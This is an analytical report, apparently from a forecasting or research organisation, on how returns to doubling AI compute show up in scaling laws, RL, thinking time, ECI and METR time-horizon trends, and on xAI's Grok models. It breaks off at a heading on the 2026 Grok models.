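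The estimate that each doubling removes roughly a tenth of the loss above the floor is therefore more reliable than any exact loss figure at the largest scale. Current models are trained on different text and with better methods than the models of 2022, so their constants, including the floor, will differ. Developers can fit such curves to their own, much larger models, but rarely publish the curves.

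### Why small changes in loss can matter

A drop of 0.006 in loss raises the typical probability of the right token only from 15.4% to 15.5%. But loss is an average per token, so the differences add up. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, the better model would give the actual text a probability about 350 times as high.

The gain may also be concentrated on a few tokens. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word, and a better model can hardly improve on them. If the entire gain fell on one token in a hundred, the average loss on those tokens would drop by 0.59, and the probability of the right token would rise by about 80%. Users would notice if those tokens determined whether a calculation or a line of code was correct. We can't tell from the average loss how much of the gain falls on such tokens, so that has to be measured separately.

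Test scores are harder to predict than loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced where predictability is lost, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the result followed compute as the models grew. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they measured the probability of the correct answer relative to the other choices offered, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

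This happens because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong choices, and a scaling law for loss doesn't predict how probability shifts among them. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct choice from 10% to 15%, and the probability of one wrong choice from 8% to 16%. It now picks the wrong answer, even though it has become better at predicting the correct one.

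Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, are more optimistic. They trained 255 models on budgets of 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and tested them on MMLU, a broad exam whose scores other researchers had considered unpredictable. With the usual question format, compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss on the exam. When the team scored the full text of each answer as well as its letter, compute explained 61%, and the best accuracy hardly changed. They could then predict loss from compute, and accuracy from loss. The prediction from loss to accuracy also worked for models from other developers.

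A model's accuracy on a test follows an S-shaped curve as its loss falls. The same drop in loss can therefore add many points when the model scores in the middle of the test's range, and almost none when the test is far too hard for it or nearly solved. Any estimate of how many points doubling compute adds needs to specify the test and the starting score.

The gains also differ by subject. In one dataset used by Held and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in compute cut the loss on science and math questions from 2.45 to 1.56. The loss on humanities questions, which started higher, fell further, from 3.16 to an expected 1.61. Among regional varieties of English, some gaps narrowed and others widened.

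### Running short of text

If each doubling of compute requires 40% more text and compute doubles every seven months, developers need about 1.8× as much text each year. The supply of good human writing doesn't grow that fast. The Chinchilla formula gives a first estimate of how much this shortage hurts model performance. The table starts from the run of 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP and compares a developer who can always find more text with one who is limited to 30 trillion tokens and puts all the extra compute into a larger model.

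| Doublings of compute | Loss above the floor, with as much text as needed | Loss above the floor, with text fixed at 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.027 |

The first doubling yields almost as much without new text. But without it, the loss stays at least 0.025 above the floor however large the model becomes, so each later doubling gains less than the one before.

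The real situation could be worse than the table suggests. In the Chinchilla formula a larger model is always better, but a model that is very large relative to its data can memorize the data instead of learning general patterns. The formula also can't tell whether a trillion tokens are all new or the same hundred billion read ten times. Bryant and Liu correct both faults with a formula that has three sources of error:

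h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

D counts only unique examples, and T counts all the examples the model sees, including repeats. The terms represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and a model that is too large for its data. The loss is E + (L0 − E) × h/(1 + h), where L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing.

Training on the same text again reduces the middle term but not the last one, so for any fixed collection of text there is a model size beyond which larger models perform worse, even with unlimited compute. The researchers observed this in a toy task, recognizing handwritten digits from 60,000 images, where the best model had about 250,000 parameters. Their formula had the smallest prediction error in 16 of 18 tests, covering images, physics simulations and language. These small tests don't show how close the largest language models are to that size,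 but they do show that a doubled cluster can lose much of its value in pretraining if the data stays the same. The formula also implies that as new data gets more expensive, a developer should buy less of it and repeat it more often.

### Twice the reinforcement learning

RL depends less on the supply of text, because it needs only tasks that a program can grade. The largest controlled study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems. The share of unseen problems that it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

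R = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^k)

R is the share solved after C units of RL compute, R0 is the share at the start, and Rmax is the ceiling that the method approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k = 1, for example, a model that has made half of its possible gain will have made two thirds after one doubling of compute, 80% after two and 89% after three. The gain from doubling RL compute can be large or very small, depending on how far along the curve the model is.

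In the main test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the result at 100,000. The prediction was very close, so they could forecast the effect of one doubling for this model and these problems. But the first cluster of 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 can supply 100,000 GPU-hours in less than an hour.

The choice of method mattered at least as much as compute. Some changes, such as the order of the problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling, while others changed the ceiling itself. When the team calculated the model's final layer with more precise numbers, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61% of problems solved, a gain that more chips alone couldn't have produced.

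*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both laws were fitted to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model, which was then trained for 150 more, nearly doubling the compute. Both predicted math scores well. The simpler law did better for a model trained only on math, and the S-curve did better for one trained on math and code, whose scores had begun to level off. Predictions for coding and planning tests were much less reliable.

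They also found that RL on one subject can damage another. After RL, the model usually solved more math problems on its first try, but often fewer when it had 1,024 tries, because it had narrowed its range of approaches. On 240 questions, it used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. But RL doesn't always narrow what a model can do. On one planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, training on math raised success within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

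RL works better on a better pretrained model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that in the study by Khatri and colleagues, a much larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models on human chess games and then improved them with RL. Longer pretraining kept helping, at least when the models had many tries. A developer that puts all its new capacity into RL may therefore soon find that the pretrained model limits its gains.

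Games provide a cleaner test of whether RL scales predictably. At Google DeepMind, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained agents in two video games for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). The raw game score didn't follow a smooth curve, so they compared agents in pairs and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess. The rating rose by about 70 points per doubling of compute, which on the usual Elo scale means an agent with twice the compute gets the higher score about 60% of the time. The trend held as they increased compute up to a hundredfold. But the best model size sometimes moved in the wrong direction as compute grew, and the researchers argue that not every environment has a scaling law.

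### Longer thinking time

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it tends to do better when it writes more of them. When OpenAI introduced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a math competition. One plotted the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer each question. Both showed almost straight lines.

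The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so equal distances along them represent equal multiples of compute. A straight line on such a chart means that each gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that even brute force produces this pattern. If a model tries a problem repeatedly and keeps the best answer, its score rises in a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%.

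In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord measured how quickly scores rise with thinking and with RL compute. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, or 9 points per doubling. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, or 5 points per doubling. OpenAI's later chart for o3, the next model, shows a similar rate, from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. In general, Ord finds that 10,000 times the RL compute gives roughly the same gain as 100 times the thinking.

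He also makes what he calls an educated guess that doubling pretraining compute is worth about as much as 2.8 times the thinking or 8 times the RL compute.

RL was still a bargain at first because developers had used so little of it. Suppose a developer doubles its total training compute, keeps pretraining the same and puts the rest into RL. At the o3 rate of 4.7 points per doubling, the gain depends on where RL started:

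| RL compute before the doubling | Growth in RL compute | Gain on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| a tenth of pretraining | 12× | about 17 points |
| equal to pretraining | 3× | about 7 points |
| far more than pretraining | 2× | about 5 points |

Grok 4 had reached roughly the middle row by July 2025, according to a chart xAI showed at its launch. Ord concluded that gains from RL that took little compute were nearly over and that most further progress would have to come from longer thinking. His calculation is sound, but it assumes that the slope stays the same. His slopes come from one developer's charts, mostly for one math competition, and the original o1 charts have no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also shift the whole curve, as more precise arithmetic did for Khatri and colleagues.

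A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for its thinking every time someone asks a question. Forethought notes that the most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute per task as the cheapest o1, and cost about $3,000 for puzzles that a person would solve for $3. At the rate AI has been getting cheaper, about 4× a year, that gap would take five years to close. Doubling the chips that serve users would let a developer double the thinking time for every request, but not serve more requests. The gain would be perhaps 9 points in the middle of the score range on a test like AIME.

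### Methods that work best at large scale

These experiments all hold the method fixed and vary the compute. To measure algorithmic progress, researchers instead compare how much compute an old and a new method need to reach the same loss. The ratio is the new method's efficiency gain.

Statistics from published models suggest that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that gain by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than 2×. Together, the ones they tested raised it by 7.9×, compared with 21.7× if their separate gains are multiplied, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, the total at small scale was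 under 100×.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The researchers trained transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage widened. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The table shows the gains they estimated by extending these curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

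| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to an early transformer | 352× |
| From the older split between model size and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| All changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Combined | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. This result is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the LSTM's slope would change it a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000× figure, reached a different conclusion about the slopes. It allowed the scaling exponents to change over time and found the effect negligible. But it used results from many different published models, while Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs directly.

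If Gundlach's team is right, some of what looks like progress in methods comes from larger clusters. The efficiency of successive transformers appears to grow 63% a year as they get larger when the baseline is an LSTM, but not at all when it is a standard transformer. A developer that already uses transformers therefore gets no benefit from doubling its cluster beyond what the Chinchilla formula predicts. Researchers fitted that formula to transformers, so it already includes their advantage over LSTMs, and adding that advantage again would count it twice.

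Scale can still matter for methods that nobody has adopted yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the available methods and T is training compute. If the methods are ahead of the hardware, doubling T quadruples capability. If the hardware is ahead, doubling T only doubles it, and better methods would help more. Another explanation the paper offers for Gundlach's result is that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected clusters to keep growing. If clusters stopped growing, researchers might look for and find different improvements.

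Larger clusters also help researchers choose between methods. Khatri and colleagues found that some RL methods that look best with little compute fall behind with more. A method like the transformer can also look only modestly better in a small test, so a researcher with little compute may discard the better method. Doubling a cluster can therefore speed up algorithmic progress by allowing larger tests as well as more of them.

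### Recipes and datasets, year by year

Improvements in training data are harder to measure, because each dataset has its own lowest achievable loss and losses on different texts aren't comparable. An experiment published in September 2026 avoided this problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The researchers chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP per model.

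At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was worth 12 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was worth 3.7 times. Most of the gain from the data came from more careful selection. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while the 2025 one uses a trained filter to choose text that improves a model.

The two gains partly overlap. Together, they improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas fully independent gains would have multiplied to 44×. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among changes to the model. At 1.57× a year, better recipes and data are worth one doubling of compute about every 18 months, while the largest site doubles every seven months.

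That comparison probably understates progress at the largest developers. Many changes to the recipes made it possible to train large models without breakdowns, but they don't help at scales where training is already stable. The comparison could understate or overstate the gains from data selection. Small models benefit from carefully chosen text because their capacity is limited, while a large model may learn more from a bigger collection of lower quality. Most newer datasets are also drawn from the same collection of web pages, so filtering can't keep producing gains indefinitely unless developers find or generate new text.

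Repeating the experiment at a larger scale would settle some of this. Testing seven recipes on each of seven datasets would take 49 runs. At 10^23 FLOP per run, 10,000 times the largest budget in the original experiment, the total would be 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization could do that much computation in about 34 hours, and a cluster twice as large could do it in about 17.

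## Statistics across released models: how capability has risen with compute

Scaling experiments isolate the effect of compute, but researchers can rarely afford to run them on models as large as the ones people use. Released models cover the whole range of sizes, but they also differ in methods, data and thinking time. Across 13 released models with usable compute estimates, models with twice the training compute score about 1.3 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on average, than others released at the same time. That is about a month's progress at the recent rate. The estimate is rough, partly because many developers no longer disclose their training compute.

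### How the ECI works

To put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, Epoch AI compares them through the models that took several of them. It assumes that each model has one level of capability, that each benchmark has one level of difficulty, and that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to enter the index.

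Only differences between capabilities matter in this formula, so Epoch AI chooses the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. How much a point adds to a test score depends on the test and on the starting score. If a is 0.1, a gain of 14 points raises a score from 50% to 80%, but from 90% to only 97%.

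The index isn't tied to any outside unit, so readers can't tell from a score of 160 what a model can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks. Treating capability as a single quantity is also a simplification, since a model can improve much more at coding than at writing. The scores are reported with decimals, but the 90% interval for a recent leading model is about six points wide, or nearly half a year of progress.

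### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses human working time as its unit. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times per task and fits a curve:

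log odds of success = α − β × log2(human time)

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success, or 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is shorter, about a fifth of the 50% horizon if β is 0.6.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and models usually finish much faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, who need longer than an employee who knows the code. Real work is messier than these self-contained tasks, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks.

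### What critics say about the time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings of the horizon are much easier than others, although they all look equally large on METR's chart. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, fitted to the data, for how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did.

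This correction gives no reason to dismiss the acceleration after 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and the best models reached about half an hour in late 2024, so the horizon grew through exactly the range where growth was easy. Each doubling since then, from half an hour to several hours, represents more improvement than the earlier ones.

The human completion times are another weak point. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. It had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.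 But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the horizon lengths, unless METR's fastest workers tended to get the hardest tasks, which the analyst couldn't check.

The tests also no longer measure the best models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the tests provide little evidence about where it would fail. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact. In May 2026, METR began labeling measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

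METR's update of November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

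Some analysts fill the gap in the measurements by converting ECI scores into time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such conversions with two developers' internal measurements. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measurement on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison shows that a horizon on tidy software tasks can't substitute for one on ordinary research work, but it doesn't directly test the conversion, because the developers' tasks differ from METR's.

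### How fast compute and capability have grown

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest site has grown more slowly, at 3.3× a year since August 2024. The two rates can differ because a training run can last longer, use a larger share of a site, or use lower-precision arithmetic. The table shows the growth of compute alongside trends in capability.

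| Measure | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | about 5× a year |
| Best ECI score | December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 points a year (90% interval 6–11) |
| Best ECI score | April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 points a year (13–18) |
| 50% time horizon | 2019 to 2025 | doubling every 196 days |
| 50% time horizon | 2023 to 2025 | doubling every 131 days (95% interval 107–161) |
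| 50% time horizon | 2024 to 2025 | doubling every 89 days |

The periods for the time horizon overlap, so the table understates the contrast between early and late growth. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used METR's older tasks and put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that changing only the tasks shortens the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The newer tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which steepened the trend.

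As of September 1, 2026, the highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's data was Claude Fable 5, released in June, with an ECI of 162.5. None of the models Epoch AI had scored from the following two months beat it, but its score was still within the range the trend predicted for mid-August, so this isn't evidence of a slowdown.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI located the change in the ECI by fitting two connected straight lines to the 17 record scores among 149 models. In the best fit, the bend falls on April 8, 2024, and the later line is 1.85 times as steep as the earlier one. When Epoch AI repeated the fit on randomly resampled data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3× to 3.1×, and the date of the bend ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. In a similar fit to time horizons, the speed-up was smaller, at 40%, and came in October 2024.

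The arrival of reasoning models is an obvious explanation, although o1 came out in September 2024, after the end of that range for the ECI. The method may explain the mismatch, because two connected lines can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused one, the best fit would start the steeper line too early.

Epoch AI's later study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a jump and compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, a math index, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This method favors curves that forecast well over those that only fit past data well.

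Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that ECI scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the analysis is much better evidence that progress sped up than of how it sped up.

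WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't targeted in RL. The acceleration may therefore be limited to the coding and math skills that RL rewards directly. But the WeirdML series includes only about a year of models from before the change, too little to detect a modest acceleration.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that models' time horizons on the WeirdML benchmark doubled every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is close to METR's doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023.

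ECI growth doubled in 2024, but there is no known doubling in the growth rate of training compute that year. Epoch AI gives a single rate for the whole period since 2020. The faster progress more likely came from a new use of compute, RL and longer thinking, than from faster growth in total compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the budgets themselves.

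### Why the trends don't give the return to a doubling

Compute grew 5× a year, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing the annual gain of 15.5 ECI points by 2.3 gives 6.7 points per doubling, but this attributes the whole gain to hardware. Developers also found better methods, selected better data, ran more RL and let models think longer. These changes happened at the same time, so a chart of capability against time can't separate their effects.

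Researchers try to separate them by estimating algorithmic progress and combining that estimate with compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is the source of the 22,000× efficiency estimate. It fits more than 200 published results with a scaling law in which the same compute achieves more each year. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

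At the central estimate, better methods add 1.5 doublings of effective compute a year, and hardware growth brings the total to 3.8. ECI scores rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024, so each doubling of effective compute would have corresponded to about 2.2 points (8.3 ÷ 3.8). Uncertainty about how much methods contribute is enough on its own to widen this to between 1.8 and 2.6 points.

After April 2024, the same calculation gives 4.0 points per doubling. Either each doubling raised scores more than before, or methods improved much faster. If a doubling still added 2.2 points, the compute needed for a given result must have halved about every two and a half months instead of every eight. The trends fit both explanations equally well, but a developer that doubles its cluster would gain almost twice as much under the first explanation as under the second.

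Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, roughly estimates that ten times the effective compute improves a model by one standard deviation on a scale of human ability, so a doubling improves it by about 0.3 standard deviations. For a person of average ability, that is a move from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. The estimate is a judgment based on several kinds of evidence, not a measurement, and it applies to effective compute rather than cluster size.

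### Comparing models with known training compute

A more direct approach is to compare models released at about the same time that used different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's data on the acceleration list time horizons from METR's older tasks for 33 models and give a numerical compute estimate for 15 of them. A regression, which fits a line to scattered data, can estimate the effect of compute from those 15 models. Including each model's release date separates this effect from improvements that every developer gained over time.

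The table gives the results of ordinary least-squares regressions on these data. The last row uses the same models' ECI scores as of September 2026. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have no ECI score, which leaves 13 models.

| Measure and sample | Change per doubling of training compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, 15 models, ignoring release date | +63% | +35% to +97% |
| Time horizon, 15 models, same release date | +18% | +2% to +37% |
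| Time horizon, 13 models since 2023, same release date | +29% | +9% to +53% |
| ECI, 13 models since 2023, same release date | +1.3 points | +0.2 to +2.3 points |

Leaving out the release date more than doubles the estimated effect of compute, because later models usually had both more compute and better methods. With the date included, doubling compute raises the ECI by as much as about one month of recent progress, and the time horizon by as much as about two months. Training compute grows 5× a year, so it doubles about every five months. On these figures, its growth explains about a fifth of the yearly rise in the ECI and two fifths of the growth in time horizons.

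These shares are probably too low. Errors in the compute figures weaken the apparent relationship, and some of the errors are large. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, for example, ranges from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers also use compute for experiments that lead to better methods, and the regression attributes this indirect contribution to the release date.

The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because four of the models are versions of DeepSeek-V3 or of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, so they aren't independent evidence. Individual models can fall far from the line. GPT-5 used less than a seventh of Grok 4's estimated compute but had a longer horizon.

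Comparing different sizes of one model provides a check on the regression estimate, because the developer used nearly the same methods and the same amount of text for each. From Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version to its 70-billion version, training compute rose tenfold and the ECI rose from 98.4 to 113.6, or 4.6 points per doubling. Between the two largest sizes of Llama 3.1, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, the gain was only 1.4 points per doubling, which is close to the regression estimate. Neither figure is precise, since the intervals for individual models are several points wide. The comparisons also exclude RL at the scale of current reasoning models.

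Greenblatt interprets 2025 similarly. By then, several developers had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and greatly expanded RL. He had thought this might bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there were no very large jumps.

### Are the gains due to more spending per task?

A developer can pay for a model to think longer on each question, which can raise its benchmark score without improving the model itself. If record scores depend on longer thinking, the trends overstate how much better the models became. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, argues that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required models that cost more to run.

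OpenAI's Pro versions allow a rough test because they use more computation per answer than the standard versions released under the same name. They hold five of the 13 record scores in Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models.

| Model | ECI, standard version | ECI, Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
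| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

From o3 to GPT-5.5, the Pro versions gained 14.2 points and the standard versions gained 11.6, so the widening difference between them accounts for about a fifth of the Pro versions' gain. Without it, progress would still have been almost twice as fast as the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models. But newer standard versions may also think longer than older ones, in which case extra spending explains more than a fifth of the gain. Each difference between a Pro version and its standard version is also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

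Falling prices are evidence against spending as the main cause. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5–10× a year. Similarly, GPT-5.4 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model of March 2026, scored 146.3 on the ECI, almost the same as o3, which had held the record eleven months earlier. If higher spending were the whole explanation, small, cheap models wouldn't match old records so quickly. Longer thinking probably explains part of the jump in 2024 and a smaller part of the progress since.

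### Missing compute figures

Of the 33 models in the comparison, 18 have no numerical compute estimate, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and every Claude model from Opus 4 onward. For some of these, Epoch AI can say only that training very likely took more than 10^25 FLOP. It has estimated compute for five others from their benchmark scores, but a regression can't use those figures because Epoch AI derived them by assuming the relationship between compute and capability that the regression is meant to estimate.

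The models that remain aren't a representative sample. Eight of the 13 since 2023 have open weights, and their developers published enough detail to calculate the compute. All eight used between 3 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The slope therefore depends heavily on rough estimates for the five closed models, and Grok 4, which used by far the most compute, influences it most. A model trained on a larger model's answers also benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total, which makes small training runs look more productive than they were.

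None of the 13 models came out in 2026, when Colossus 2 grew more than fivefold. Outside researchers can still measure new models' capability, but for most of these models they can no longer compare it with training compute. Giving an outside evaluator access to a developer's records doesn't fully solve this problem for the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

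## Case histories: what models gained after their developers' clusters grew

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the clearest test of how a larger cluster affects a developer's models, because it expanded in public and faster than its rivals. Better models followed five to nine months after its main expansions, but it never kept a lead for long. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed less about their hardware, but their histories suggest that new methods can matter as much as several doublings of training compute.

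### From Grok 2 to Grok 4

xAI released Grok 2 in August 2024, shortly before Colossus 1 came online over the Labor Day weekend, as Fortune (2024) reported. xAI trained Grok 3 there, put its training compute at about ten times Grok 2's, and released it in February 2025. Epoch AI lists it as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. A run of 100 days on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization comes to 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put Grok 2 at roughly 3 × 10^25.

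xAI's launch tables give both models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. The GPQA score rose from 56.0% to 75.4%, and the MMLU-Pro score from 75.5% to 79.9%. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the gain per doubling was about 6 points on one test and 1.3 on the other. Compute alone would probably have added less, since xAI also had six months to improve its data and methods.

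For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI kept pretraining compute the same as for Grok 3. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute for RL as it had for Grok 3. RL then used as much compute as pretraining, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025). Grok 3's RL must therefore have used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining, so total training compute rose from 1.1 to 2.0 times the pretraining amount, or by a factor of 1.8. This near-doubling came after the cluster itself had doubled to 200,000 chips.

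The absolute figures are less certain. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and, in a separate analysis, at 246 million H100-hours. Together, these imply the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak, above the usual 30–50%. Either xAI did part of the training with 8-bit numbers or one of the estimates is wrong. At 30–50% utilization, the same chip time would yield 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI warns that its estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague".

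"Equal" RL could also mean either equal chip time or equal FLOP. Chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining because they spend much of the time generating answers. When Epoch AI estimates other models' compute from disclosed chip time, it assumes 5–20% utilization for RL and 15–35% for pretraining. If xAI meant equal chip time, RL may have used only about half as many FLOP as pretraining.

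TBPN Digest reports that Grok 4 scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, against 26.9% for the runner-up. xAI reached that score with Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model on each question, so some of the margin came from using more computing to answer. TBPN Digest interprets a perfect score on the AIME 2025 math competition as a sign that the problems had leaked into the training data.

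The lead was short, because OpenAI released GPT-5, with its longer time horizon, a month later.

### The 2026 Grok models

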